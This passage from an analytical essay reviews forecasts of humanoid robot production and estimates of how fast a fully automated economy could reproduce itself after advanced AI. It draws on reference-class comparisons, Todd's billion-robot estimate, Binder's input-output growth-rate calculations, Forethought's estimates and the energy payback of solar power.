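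Market researchers expect growth to slow. For 2030, Smart Analytics Global forecasts half a million humanoids, IDC over 750,000 and Bank of America 1.2 million. From each firm's forecast or count for 2026, output would double roughly every 12 to 16 months. IDC raised its forecast by about half between April and September. The forecasts assume that the market develops gradually, so they don't show how fast factories could respond if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work.

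### Forecasting from past surges

A forecaster can estimate how many robots could be built in the first years by collecting past cases in which demand for a complicated product suddenly jumped, called a reference class, and using the growth in production as a base rate. The forecaster doesn't need to foresee every obstacle, because strikes, missing parts and bad designs already affected growth in the past cases. However, those cases have to be similar enough to the new one.

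Denain and Rivière use mainly wartime examples. In the table below, a yearly growth factor of 1.25 means output rises 25% a year. The last column applies each later growth factor for three years to an industry that starts at 200,000 humanoids a year.

| Case | Growth factor before | Growth factor after | After ÷ before | Humanoids a year after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 4.4 million |
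| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 17.9 million |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 1.4 million |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 20.1 million |
| US and EU artillery shells, since the invasion of Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 million |
| FPV drones worldwide, since the invasion of Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 0.5 million |

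During the Second World War, American car factories switched to military vehicles, and output grew for years, then fell sharply when the orders stopped. Synthetic rubber production grew fastest, but it started from almost nothing, and building the industry took four years even with government money and wartime urgency. FPV drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Their production began in small workshops rather than large factories and rose to over two million a year. Their growth factor in the table is modest, probably because the world was already making many drones.

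Denain and Rivière conclude that in the most comparable cases, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. This range fits the planes, the tanks and the shells, but not rubber or drones. To turn it into a forecast, they imagine that robots become capable at the end of 2027. If output is then N a year and was growing by a factor g, and the shock multiplies that factor by a, output after t years is

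N × (g × a)^t

Denain and Rivière assume that humanoid production will have reached about 200,000 a year and that its growth will have slowed to a doubling every nine months, which makes the annual growth factor, g, about 2.5. Over three years, that growth alone would multiply output by 16. Output is also multiplied by a each year, so it would reach 8.8 million a year if a is 1.4 and 34 million if a is 2.2. They give a range of roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

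The starting figure looks reasonable so far. Shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were equivalent to 64,000 a year. That rate would have to double about every ten months to reach 200,000 by the end of 2027.

The growth factors look less secure. Multiplying 2.5 by 1.4 to 2.2 gives yearly growth of 3.5 to 5.5 times. Growth of 5.5 times is faster than in any of the six cases, and 3.5 times is faster than in four of them. Denain and Rivière in effect assume that an industry already growing unusually fast will speed up by the same proportion as one growing slowly. American tank production did something like this, but it is only one case. If the growth factors after the shock are a better guide than the ratios, the last column gives a range of 0.5 to 20 million, with a median of about 3 million.

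The comparison with war could also be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth far more to their makers than tanks were, so companies could spend more on removing each obstacle. But wartime governments could order a car company to stop making cars and redirect its steel, while a robot company has to outbid other buyers for materials and may worry that demand will fall before a new factory has paid for itself. The cases are also mostly surges that succeeded, which makes them a somewhat optimistic guide.

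### What factories and parts would allow

Denain and Rivière's other method is to identify the physical limits on production. They again assume a demand shock at the end of 2027 and estimate yearly output three years later.

| Type | From the reference class | Clearly achievable | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 10–30 million | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Quadrupeds | 15–60 million | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
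| Drones | 150–600 million (range shared with wheeled robots) | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

They think producing more than 15 million humanoids a year would require things to go unusually well, and would probably require the robots to have simple hands. The estimate from constraints is lower than the one from the reference class largely because building new factories would take up much of 2028, leaving about two years of rapid growth instead of three. If output followed its old trend during 2028, it would reach about 500,000 a year. If it then multiplied by 3.5 to 5.5 each year for two years, it would reach 6 to 15 million a year.

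The remaining difference comes from precision reducers. Suppliers' current expansion plans would support roughly 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030, the same range that Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable. The 5 to 10 million range depends on suppliers expanding at least tenfold in response to the shock. It is much less certain, because gear makers have never had to expand that much. For drones, which need no precision reducers and can be assembled in small workshops, the two methods give nearly the same estimate.

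These figures are all annual production rates at the end of 2030, and fewer robots than that would exist by then. If production grew at a constant percentage rate from 500,000 a year at the end of 2028 to ten million a year at the end of 2030, factories would make only about six million humanoids in those two years. If each worked around the clock at human speed, they could do the work of about 25 million people on 40-hour weeks. That would be a big change for some industries, but a small part of the world's physical work.

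### Benjamin Todd's billion robots a year

*How quickly could robots scale up?* (Benjamin Todd, 2025) gives a much larger estimate, suggesting that converted car factories could produce around a billion robots a year within five years. Todd presents this as an order-of-magnitude estimate and assumes that the robots can substitute for people in physical jobs.

He first asks whether anyone would want so many. Todd takes a price of $100,000 for a humanoid and assumes that costs fall 20% with every doubling of production, as they have for solar energy. After n doublings, the cost is

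C = $100,000 × 0.8^n

If production doubles ten times, which is about a thousandfold increase, the cost of a humanoid falls to about $10,700. Since a humanoid contains about a tenth of the material in a car, Todd thinks the cost might eventually fall to $1,000, or $2,000 if precise joints stay expensive.

A $10,000 robot that works day and night for three years costs about 40 cents an hour. Todd adds a third of the purchase price each year for maintenance, which roughly doubles the hourly cost, and 3 cents an hour for electricity. Running the AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but if that fell by two-thirds each year, it would be less than 2 cents after six years. The total would then be under a dollar an hour, and at that price Todd expects demand to reach about a billion robots a year.

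The answer depends heavily on the 20% figure. Todd notes that estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%. After ten doublings, the robot would cost $60,000 at 5% and $600 at 40%.

A rough check against 2026 prices suggests a slower decline than Todd's 20% per doubling. Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (2026) reports that the average price of a humanoid fell from $37,000 to $29,600 in a year, while shipments rose 5.3-fold. That is a 20% fall over about 2.4 doublings, or only 9% per doubling. At that rate, the price wouldn't reach $10,000 until the industry made roughly 130 million robots a year. At Todd's rate, about 1.5 million a year would be enough.

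This check is crude, because the average price also changes when buyers choose smaller robots or makers accept lower profits. Humanoids are already much cheaper than Todd assumed, though the cheap ones can't do most manual work. The learning curve matters less than it seems for the first few years, because even a $60,000 robot would cost under $5 an hour with maintenance. In rich countries, production would therefore probably limit sales before price did.

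Todd estimates robot production from the weight of cars made each year. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms in total. If converted car plants could produce half that weight in robots of 80 kilograms each, they would make about 840 million robots a year. He rounds this to a billion and suggests the conversion might take under five years, since car companies switched to making tanks and planes within a few years during the Second World War.

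Weight is a poor measure of how much manufacturing a product needs. A robot has many more joints per kilogram than a car, and workers have to assemble and calibrate each joint. One reader replied that robot materials might need twice as much processing per kilogram. Measuring by floor space instead would mean a bigger correction. Denain and Rivière assume that a robot factory makes slightly fewer robots per square foot than a car plant makes cars. At that rate, converting every car plant in the world would yield about 80 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's figure.

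Parts are a bigger problem. At 22 reducers each, 840 million humanoids would need about 18 billion reducers, roughly 1,100 times today's supply. Suppliers would have to double their output every six months for five years, close to the rate at which American tank production grew after the shock. Converting car factories wouldn't fill the gap, because few of their machines can cut gears precisely enough for a robot's joints.

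A commenter on Todd's post raises a similar objection about manufacturing. The commenter argues that factories are seldom the bottleneck, because a large plant depends on several layers of suppliers and an uninterrupted flow of materials. The commenter adds that electric cars are simple compared with humanoids, that each robot would need time for calibration and testing, and that such machines are still built by hand in laboratories, and expects scaling up to take 20 years. AgiBot's 9,700 robots in six months show that the industry has moved beyond building by hand, but not that suppliers could support a large expansion.

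Some of the other objections are weaker. One reply suggested that a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's lithium production. With two kilowatt-hours of batteries each, the robots would need about as much battery capacity as the world's factories already make in a year, which would still be an enormous new demand. Another reader pointed out that a car running almost continuously for three years would cover about a million miles and wear out several transmissions, so robot maintenance could cost much more than Todd assumed. Even if the hourly cost doubled or tripled, a robot would still be cheaper than a worker in a rich country.

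Todd says the scale-up would probably take much longer if robot makers can't use car plants. Growing from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes almost 17 doublings, or about 17 years at one doubling a year. He says Tesla's car production more than doubled in many years. He guesses that superintelligent AI could make the scale-up 2 to 10 times as fast as past experience suggests, which would shorten the 17 years to about two to eight.

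Some readers expected much faster growth. One guessed that, with wartime priority but only human managers, annual production might grow tenfold each year and reach a billion robots within five years. None of the cases in the table above grew even half that fast. The same reader guessed that, with superintelligent AI in charge, annual production could reach a billion humanoids after about one year. The AI would study the records of many manufacturers and, within a week, plan the conversion of existing factories. After six months, those factories would be making robots at a rate of a million a year.

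One reader argues that better management can save a lot of time, because SpaceX seems to move about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin while facing the same physical bottlenecks. This is a fair reason to expect some speed-up. But going from a million robots a year to a billion in six months would mean doubling output every 18 days. Steel moulds alone can take months to make, so AI would have to invent much faster ways of making the parts as well as manage the factories better.

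### AI managers and robot workers

Denain and Rivière's estimates assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion. AI managers could find suppliers, design production lines and trace faults much faster. If they shortened factory construction in 2028 from a year to six months, output at the end of 2030 would rise by only about 20% to 50%, because the industry would gain half a year of faster growth. If they instead raised the yearly growth factor by half for two years, output would be 2.25 times as high, but they would have to speed up the parts suppliers as well as the final assembly plants.

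The figures for new production also leave out existing machines. Factories have about five million industrial robots, nearly as many as all the humanoids that would be built by the end of 2030 on the optimistic path above. Some could get better software almost immediately, though many would also need cameras or new grippers. Most are fixed in one place, so they couldn't replace a worker who moves around a building, but they could take over more of the work in their own factories, including those that make robot parts.

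Todd mentions that robots could help build more robots, as do Denain and Rivière, but neither analysis includes this in its main calculation. Denain and Rivière expect it to matter only after the first few waves of production, and Forethought likewise puts a period of AI-directed human labour before fully automated robot factories. Robot labour would add little at first because there would be plenty of people to hire. Even Denain and Rivière's plants for ten million humanoids a year would need well under a million workers. The exception would be if robots could do something the available workers couldn't, such as precise assembly through the night. Robot labour would matter more once factories, mines and suppliers were expanding too fast to find enough people.

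## How fast automated industry could reproduce itself

Robot makers depend on mines, gear factories and power plants where people still do most of the work, and the number of workers can't double in a year. If machines can do every task in production, an assumption called full automation, this limit disappears because factories can build more machines to do the work. Growth then depends on how quickly machines and buildings can produce more of themselves. The fastest possible rate, reached when people reinvest all output, is the maximum reproduction rate. Economists also call it the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it.

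### An economy that makes only steel and machines

A hypothetical economy has 100 identical machines. In a year, each can make either 20 tonnes of steel or one new machine, and a new machine contains five tonnes of steel. A tenth of the machines wear out every year.

The economy grows fastest with 20 machines making steel and 80 making machines. The 20 produce 400 tonnes, exactly what the 80 new machines need. Ten of the new machines replace worn-out ones, so the stock grows at a rate of g = 0.7 a year. If each new machine starts work immediately, growth compounds continuously and

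doubling time = ln 2 / g = 0.693 / 0.7 ≈ 1 year

Any other division of the machines slows growth. With 50 machines on each product, the economy makes 1,000 tonnes of steel but can use only 250, and g falls to 0.4. A real economy also starts with the wrong mix, and correcting it would take several years.

Some improvements would raise the maximum rate much more than others. If the machines made steel twice as fast, the rate would rise from 0.70 to just 0.79, because only a fifth of the machines make steel. If they made new machines twice as fast, it would rise to 1.23.

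With hundreds of products, the calculation needs a list x of how much each industry makes:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Ax is what industries use up in production, such as the steel in a machine. Dx is what replaces worn-out equipment. B lists the equipment and buildings each industry needs per unit of yearly output, so gBx is the new capital needed to grow at rate g. A computer finds the mix of industries that satisfies the equation with the highest g.

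### The calculation from US accounts

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, calculates this rate for the United States in a series of articles called *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He calculates A for 398 industries from the government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what industries buy from each other. B and D come from official estimates of the equipment and buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out. Binder adds the roads, water systems and public power companies that industry relies on, which raises the total capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

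He assumes full automation but no other new technology. The table shows the annual growth rate and doubling time as he adds each correction.

| Corrections included | Emergency operation | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 (10.5 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| Depletion of ores and fuels | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
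| Construction lags | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| Consumption | 0.32 (26 months) | 0.57 (15 months) |

In emergency operation, factories run around the clock, as in a war, but still stop for maintenance. In the last column, they never stop. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the two. If factories kept their present hours, the growth rate with every correction applied would be 0.23 per year, a doubling time of three years.

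Replacing workers costs little in this calculation. At $30 an hour, a year of round-the-clock labour is worth about $260,000, so a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks. At Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power, one $425,000 server could do the thinking of about 130 people working ordinary hours. A later essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), claims that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't affect growth significantly. Binder's earlier figures don't really support this. If robots cost ten times as much and each worker's replacement needs ten times as much computing, the growth rate in emergency operation falls from 0.79 to 0.46, and the doubling time rises from 10.5 months to 18.

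To account for depletion, Binder assumes that mines and oil and gas fields will need twice as much equipment per unit of output. Metals account for little of this increase. Iron ore is plentiful, and the main worry is copper. Ore mined today contains about 0.5% copper, compared with 2% in 1900. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of buildings and equipment means mining about as much again as in all of history. Binder estimates that copper mines would need 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne after that doubling, and 3.3 times as much for an economy ten times the present size. Aluminium could replace copper in most cables and motors, though the motors would be bulkier.

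Oil is a tighter constraint, because building an economy five times the present size with today's methods would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, and only about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Coal would last much longer but would do enormous damage to the climate, so Binder also models a switch to electricity. At projected 2030 costs, the rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power and to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of batteries.

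Both figures are well below the 0.70 in the table, although Binder intends that row to cover the cost of replacing fossil fuels. That value is close to the 0.68 he found for solar panels without batteries. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that even four hours of battery storage is far too little for a reliable electricity supply, and Binder agreed. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would therefore probably grow more slowly than the later rows suggest, unless it improved its technology.

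### How construction time slows growth

In a fast-growing economy, waiting for a factory is expensive, because its materials could have produced more machines in the meantime.

Suppose a stock of capital K produces new capital at the rate g₀K, but each new piece takes a time L to enter service. Whatever enters service today was made when the stock was smaller. If the stock grows at rate g, it was smaller by a factor of exp(−g × L), so

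g = g₀ × exp(−g × L)

Because g is on both sides of the formula, the easiest way to solve it is to guess a value and keep substituting the result. With g₀ = 0.79 and a lag of half a year, a first guess of 0.79 gives 0.53, then 0.61, then 0.58, and the values settle at about 0.59. Doubling then takes 14 months instead of 10.5. The six-month lag adds only 3.5 months to each doubling because machines already in service keep producing while new ones are under construction.

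The formula treats the whole economy as one industry, but its result is close to that of Binder's full calculation when he assumes the same lag for equipment and buildings.

| Lag for all new capital | Rate from the formula | Binder's rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 3 months | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 0.58 |

For his main results, Binder assumes a lag of about one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Six months corresponds to a building that takes about a year to put up, because builders use some materials at the start and others just before the end, so the average wait is roughly half the construction time. These lags reduce the 0.79 to 0.66. Doubling the construction time, and so the lag for buildings, would reduce it only a little further, to 0.59.

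Long lags matter more when the economy could otherwise grow quickly. With a half-year lag, an economy that could otherwise grow at a rate of 2 per year grows at only 1.13. Doubling its underlying productivity to 4 raises the actual rate by only about half, to 1.7. Past a certain point, finishing factories sooner helps more than designing factories that produce more.

### How much people consume

People would also want to use some of the output. Binder estimates how much with a standard economic model of saving, in which

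g = (maximum rate − ρ) / η

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as people consume more. When η is high, people save less in a boom because they know they will soon be rich anyway. Published estimates of η run from about 1 to 2. Binder's results fit η = 1.5 and a discount rate of 10% a year. That rate is high, but he thinks a high rate might be reasonable if people feared that war or another disaster would destroy their investments.

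This correction is the largest in the table, and it depends on people's choices rather than on what machines can do. Binder's essay gives a simpler case in which people reinvest half of all output and the economy doubles every 20 months. He expects competition to push reinvestment higher. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting all their output, but one consumed half of its output, the other would be producing about twice as much after two years.

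One reader wondered who would be "buying a car every other day" in such an economy. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so ordinary demand could support several doublings. Beyond that, growth this fast would need some other purpose, and another reader suggested arms races, which have no natural limit.

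### Two rougher estimates

Forethought reached similar figures a year earlier with much simpler methods. One compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints billions, but must mean trillions). If all that value went into new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years. Labour makes up roughly half the cost of this production, and robots wouldn't be free, but Forethought expects the gains from round-the-clock operation to outweigh the cost of robots. It then guesses that better management by AI would make doubling two to four times as fast, bringing the estimate to a year or less.

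This calculation counts a factory's output of soft drinks as if it could become machine tools. It also leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories. Binder's tables handle both problems, so his estimate deserves more weight. The two estimates aren't independent, because Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the approach.

Forethought's other method starts from an estimate that a robot's earnings could cover its price in five months. That price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, which the owner spreads over perhaps ten years. If the robot population had to double every year, each year's robots would have to cover the full cost of new factories, making the factory part of the price ten times as large. With a two-year doubling time, it would be only five times as large, and the robots would have more time to earn the money. Forethought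 therefore lengthens the estimate to one or two years, then shortens it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of today's price.

Forethought is less definite than these figures suggest. It estimates in its main text that the first doublings would take "on the order of a year", but concludes in its appendix that they would probably take a few years. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

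Later doublings should be faster. If experience makes robots and factories half as expensive to build, the same effort produces twice as many and the growth rate doubles. Forethought expects costs to halve after every one to five doublings of the robot population, based on learning curves in other industries. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and costs halve every three doublings. The second doubling then takes 9.5 months and the third takes 7.6. Ten doublings take 4.4 years, compared with ten years if costs stayed the same. If costs halve only every five doublings, ten doublings take 5.8 years.

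Cheaper robots don't make concrete set faster, however, so learning has to shorten construction as well as cut costs. In the first example, the seventh doubling would take three months without a construction lag, but six months with a half-year lag. Forethought also warns that any necessary type of machine or building with a slower learning curve than robots could hold back the rest.

### What redesigned production could add

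Apart from the learning estimates, the estimates so far assume that machines use roughly today's production methods, which suit an economy where labour is expensive and capital is cheap. Automation would reverse those relative costs, and Binder's third article in the series estimates how much faster an economy could grow after adapting its methods. He now gives each industry its own construction lag and assumes that AI removes all waiting for permits. Before any change in production methods, the growth rate is 0.68.

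The most reliable gain comes from removing whatever exists only for human workers, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. This raises the rate to 0.88. Binder then adds three less certain changes:

- **Better management.** In a typical industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more than average from the same inputs. Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of this gap.
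- **Less durable equipment.** If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billionfold during the life of a machine that lasts 30 years. It would do better to build cheaper machines that wear out sooner.
- **More labour and less equipment.** Robots and computing would replace a worker for about 8% of the wage, so factories could use many more workers with simpler machines.

With all four changes, the rate reaches 1.28 a year, or 1.41 if engineers can simplify equipment as much as Binder thinks possible. Those limits on simplification are estimates by Anthropic's model Claude and are not based on measurements. The labour figure is also shaky, because Binder takes economists' measurements of how companies respond to small changes in wages and applies them to a fall of more than 90%.

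Binder finds some historical support for simpler methods. Input-output tables for 1947 imply a maximum growth rate more than twice that of 2017, because manufacturers replaced workers with expensive machines in the intervening decades. A 1947 steel mill needed more people but less equipment per tonne, which would be an advantage if robots did the work. For 97 products that he can compare over time, Binder has a computer choose the best method from five different years. Using only the products with the most reliable comparisons, and removing offices and other human facilities, he gets a growth rate of 1.12 a year. Using all 97 and adding better management and less durable equipment gives 1.69 to 1.84.

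His central estimate is a rate between 1 and 2, or a doubling in about four to eight months. This estimate leaves out consumption and depletion. With the same saving rule as before, doubling would take roughly seven to 14 months, and moving away from fossil fuels could lengthen that time further.

### How quickly a power supply can pay back its energy

Better technology could raise these rates again, but every machine takes energy to build. The energy payback time is how long a power source must run to produce the energy that went into making it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than

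g = 1 / payback time

or 0.1 a day, which means doubling in about a week. Even if everything else were free, the panels couldn't supply the energy for their own replacements any sooner.

With today's solar panels, energy would be the tightest limit. Binder's fourth article estimates that solar electricity takes about 1.6 years to pay back the energy invested in it, including the whole supply chain, while machine tools produce enough to replace themselves in 29 days and steelworks in 18. But even if energy were free, the maximum growth rate in his model of the present fossil-fuelled economy, without construction lags, would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because the supply of steel and machine tools would then limit growth.

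Binder asks how little energy it could take to build a solar power system that had to last only one year. Ordinary panels are heavy mostly because they have to survive outdoors for decades. His panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots would unroll over the ground and staple down. It uses two thin layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing material that manufacturers don't yet use on a large scale. Batteries made from iron ore would store power for the night, and aluminium lines would carry power up to 1,000 kilometres. The whole system would take 10.4 days to generate as much energy as was used to build it.

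The factories that make the system also take energy to build. The faster the economy grows, the younger its factories are and the less each has produced. For this design, measuring time in days, Binder finds

1/g = 10.4 + 154g

The first term is the energy in the system itself, and the second is the energy in the factories. Solving the equation gives a growth rate of about 0.054 a day, so the system doubles in 13 days. Including the time needed to process materials and build the factories raises this to 16 days. Other versions, with shorter power lines or no batteries, double in nine to 23 days.

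These are limits on the power supply, not forecasts for an economy. Some of the design is untested. One catalyst in the batteries has to last a year, but researchers have run it only for hundreds of hours. Claude sized the factories and assumed that the trucks and other transport equipment could be 19 times lighter, per unit of energy passing through them, than in today's trucking industry. The perovskite contains caesium and iodine, and known reserves of these would run out at about 100 terawatts, five or six times today's world energy use. Different designs or iodine from seawater might solve that.

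Binder says robots, vehicles and chips might be harder to reproduce than power systems because their supply chains are longer. In an economy that doubled every 16 days, demand would grow about fiftyfold during the three months it takes to make an advanced chip, so manufacturers would have to start making far more chips than anyone needed at the time.

In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Epoch AI says the solar design is the only public example it could think of that combines detailed engineering for a future technology with explicit assumptions about AI. It calls for similar work on other technologies.

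### Insects, rats and tiny factories

Living things reproduce much faster than factories. Forethought notes that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. It uses animals with brains for the comparison because bacteria, which can double in hours, may be too simple to build anything complicated. If its learning curves held until robots used 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, about a billionfold increase in their number, the doubling time would also fall to days or hours, but few people would trust a learning curve extrapolated that far.

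In the discussion of Forethought's note, one reader argued that solar panels limit growth because they take so long to generate the energy used to make them. Another replied that duckweed, a small floating plant, can double in a day or two, so physics doesn't require this to take a year. That reply is right about energy, but duckweed doesn't have to send power across a continent or make steel, motors or chips. A rat colony can double in six weeks, but it doesn't have to make those goods either, and something else must produce its food. Epoch AI calls such comparisons weak evidence on their own, though they prove that physical things can double very fast.

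Organisms reproduce quickly partly because they are small. An engineer who commented on Binder's third article calculated that a machine shop built at one-fifth scale and running day and night could reproduce itself in about five weeks. He argued that most industrial processes run about five times as fast at that scale, although ovens and electric motors don't. The small shops would multiply first and make full-sized machines later. Nobody has built such a shop, and it would still need chips and materials from outside.

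### Testing the assumptions

Binder's results are maximum rates, so they can't establish how fast an economy will actually grow. In a comment on Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, Vasco Grilo says the calculations show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence about how likely it is. The calculations all assume full automation. Without it, the tasks that machines do badly could make growth accelerate "remarkably slow[ly]", as Jones and Tonetti put it. However, the assumption has to hold in construction, mining, manufacturing and energy, but not for babysitters or lawyers, because the fastest-growing economy hardly uses them.

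Holding production methods fixed could make the estimates too low or too high. Better designs would speed up growth, as the third article suggests. But the fastest-growing economy devotes 17% of its output to machinery, compared with 1% in the United States today, and Binder assumes that an industry expanding this much can keep using the same inputs per machine. The industry would probably gain from experience, but it might also run short of an input that was never scarce before.

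Data from other rich countries seem to give results similar to those from American data. Binder repeated the simplest version of the calculation, with free labour and present operating hours, for 18 rich countries. Excluding Britain and Ireland, where the data are unreliable, doubling times ranged from one year in France to 1.8 years in Germany. He couldn't find reliable figures for China, the country most likely to build robots at this scale, but expects its doubling time to be somewhat shorter because its industries use more labour and less equipment. The calculation treats each country as if it did not trade. The United States imports many of its electronics and machine parts, so Binder in effect assumes that it could make these at home as efficiently as it makes similar goods now.

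His use of dollars to stand for tonnes and kilowatt-hours is a fairly small problem. If steel doubled in price, the recorded cost of steel in every machine would double, but so would the recorded output of every steelworks, and the growth rate would stay the same. A bigger problem is that each industry sells many products, and the tables assign the industry's average inputs to all of them. A dollar of machinery might buy a simple pump or part of a machine that prints chips, but the tables treat both the same. The figures for capital are even less detailed. They cover only about 70 broad industries, so a chip plant gets the average for all electronics, although it needs unusually expensive equipment.

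One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suspected that chips would be the main bottleneck for this sort of reason. Binder doubted it but conceded that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry. The effect of averaging is visible in his American results, where the rate is 0.54 with 45 broad industries and 0.61 with 398 narrower ones, although the two calculations also use different capital data. An error of that size changes the doubling time by less than two months, but a single part that nobody can make quickly could cause a much longer delay that would not show up in the tables.

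## The transition from today's economy

Even if machines could do every task tomorrow, the economy couldn't immediately grow at its maximum reproduction rate. Rapid growth needs machinery, metals and construction, but today's economy mostly makes consumer goods and services. Many of its facilities, such as restaurant kitchens, couldn't produce goods like steel beams even if robots ran them.

To reach the 17% share that machinery has in Binder's fastest-growing economy, American machinery output would have to grow about twentyfold, even if the output of everything else stayed the same. That is a little over four doublings, which would take 13 months at three months per doubling. Machinery makers would also need far more steel, buildings and electricity, so other industries would have to grow too.

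### A small automated sector inside the old economy

Binder first estimates the length of the transition with a simple model. Investors build a fully automated sector alongside the existing economy, which stays the same size. The new sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital K grows at the maximum reproduction rate r. The old economy, with yearly output Y, also contributes a share f of its output as new capital each year. Together, these give

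dK/dt = r × K + f × Y

If the new sector starts from nothing, its capital after t years is

K = (f × Y / r) × (e^(r × t) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old one. If producing a dollar of output a year takes k dollars of capital, this happens when K = k × Y. Solving for the time gives

T = (1/r) × ln(1 + r × k / f)

In the United States, k is about 3. Americans invest about 18% of yearly output, and about 13% of output goes into physical things such as buildings and equipment. Binder treats 13% as a rough upper limit on f, because most of the rest of the economy makes things that an automated factory can't use. If investors put in the full 13% and r is 0.6, total output doubles in about 4.5 years. If they put in only 0.1%, doubling takes 12.5 years.

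| Share of output invested | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 years | 4.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 1% | 15.0 years | 8.7 years | 4.9 years |
| 0.1% | 22.7 years | 12.5 years | 6.8 years |

If the reproduction rate r is 0.6, cutting investment by a factor of 130 makes the transition take less than three times as long, because the new sector builds most of its own capital. Halving the investment adds about one doubling, which takes 14 months. Halving the reproduction rate causes a longer delay because it slows every doubling.

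The bottom row is probably too optimistic. A tenth of a percent of American output is about $30 billion a year, and one advanced chip plant can cost $20 billion. A self-reproducing economy also needs mines, steelworks and power stations, and investors can't build a thousandth of each. A very small automated sector would have to buy many of its parts from the old economy for years, only as fast as the old economy could make them.

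### Which industries would hold up the rest

Binder's more detailed model covers 71 American industries and has no separate automated sector. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much each industry produces and how much new equipment it gets. No industry can produce more than its equipment allows. Consumption and net exports stay at today's level throughout the transition.

If a planner's final goal is far enough away, it has little effect on most of the plan. Someone who wants as many shoes as possible in twenty years should first build machines that make more machines, and switch to shoe factories near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey saves time by taking the motorway even if it isn't the most direct route.

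In this model, machinery and metals output doubles within months because it starts so far below what rapid growth requires. Construction takes longer, and electricity and other utilities take longest. Energy is already a large part of the economy, so there is little spare capacity to redirect, and power stations need a lot of equipment per dollar of output. Since every industry uses energy, Binder considers utility output the best single measure of the economy's size.

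| Years until utilities produce | Twice as much | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present operating hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Emergency operation | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

These figures leave out construction time. The first doubling takes longest because the planner spends much of it correcting the mix of industries. By the third doubling, the economy is growing almost as fast as it can. At present operating hours, free robot labour would save only about two months on the first doubling. Running factories around the clock would save almost two years, because it raises output without the need to build anything.

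Binder then adds construction lags and limits how much of its output the economy can save and invest. The next table assumes emergency operation.

| Largest share of output saved | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

He thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years. With 50% saving and a half-year lag, the second takes another 2.3 years. Saving more than about 70% doesn't help, because the industries that make machines and buildings can't expand any faster.

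Taking apart existing buildings and equipment wouldn't help much either. The United States has about $50 trillion worth, but most are in use, and a house contains little that a factory needs. Even unrealistically efficient recycling saves Binder's planner a few months at most.

Robots aren't the tightest limit in this model. Their number passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder finds this broadly consistent with Denain and Rivière's estimates of early robot production. But he starts counting when robots can already do every job, and he allows no time for building the first robot factories.

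Binder points out that the early lags could be longer than he assumes, because investors may take a while to start redirecting money and builders will still be learning to automate construction. But the economy will probably have begun to shift towards machinery before full automation arrives. The planner also makes his estimate optimistic, because it never builds the wrong factory. Real investors would have to guess how much steel others will want in three years, and some would guess badly.

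### AI directing human workers

Part of this shift could happen before capable robots exist. Once AI can do nearly all cognitive work, it can plan construction projects, run supply chains and direct people doing manual work. Forethought estimates a tenfold increase in physical output in this phase, based on three separate gains.

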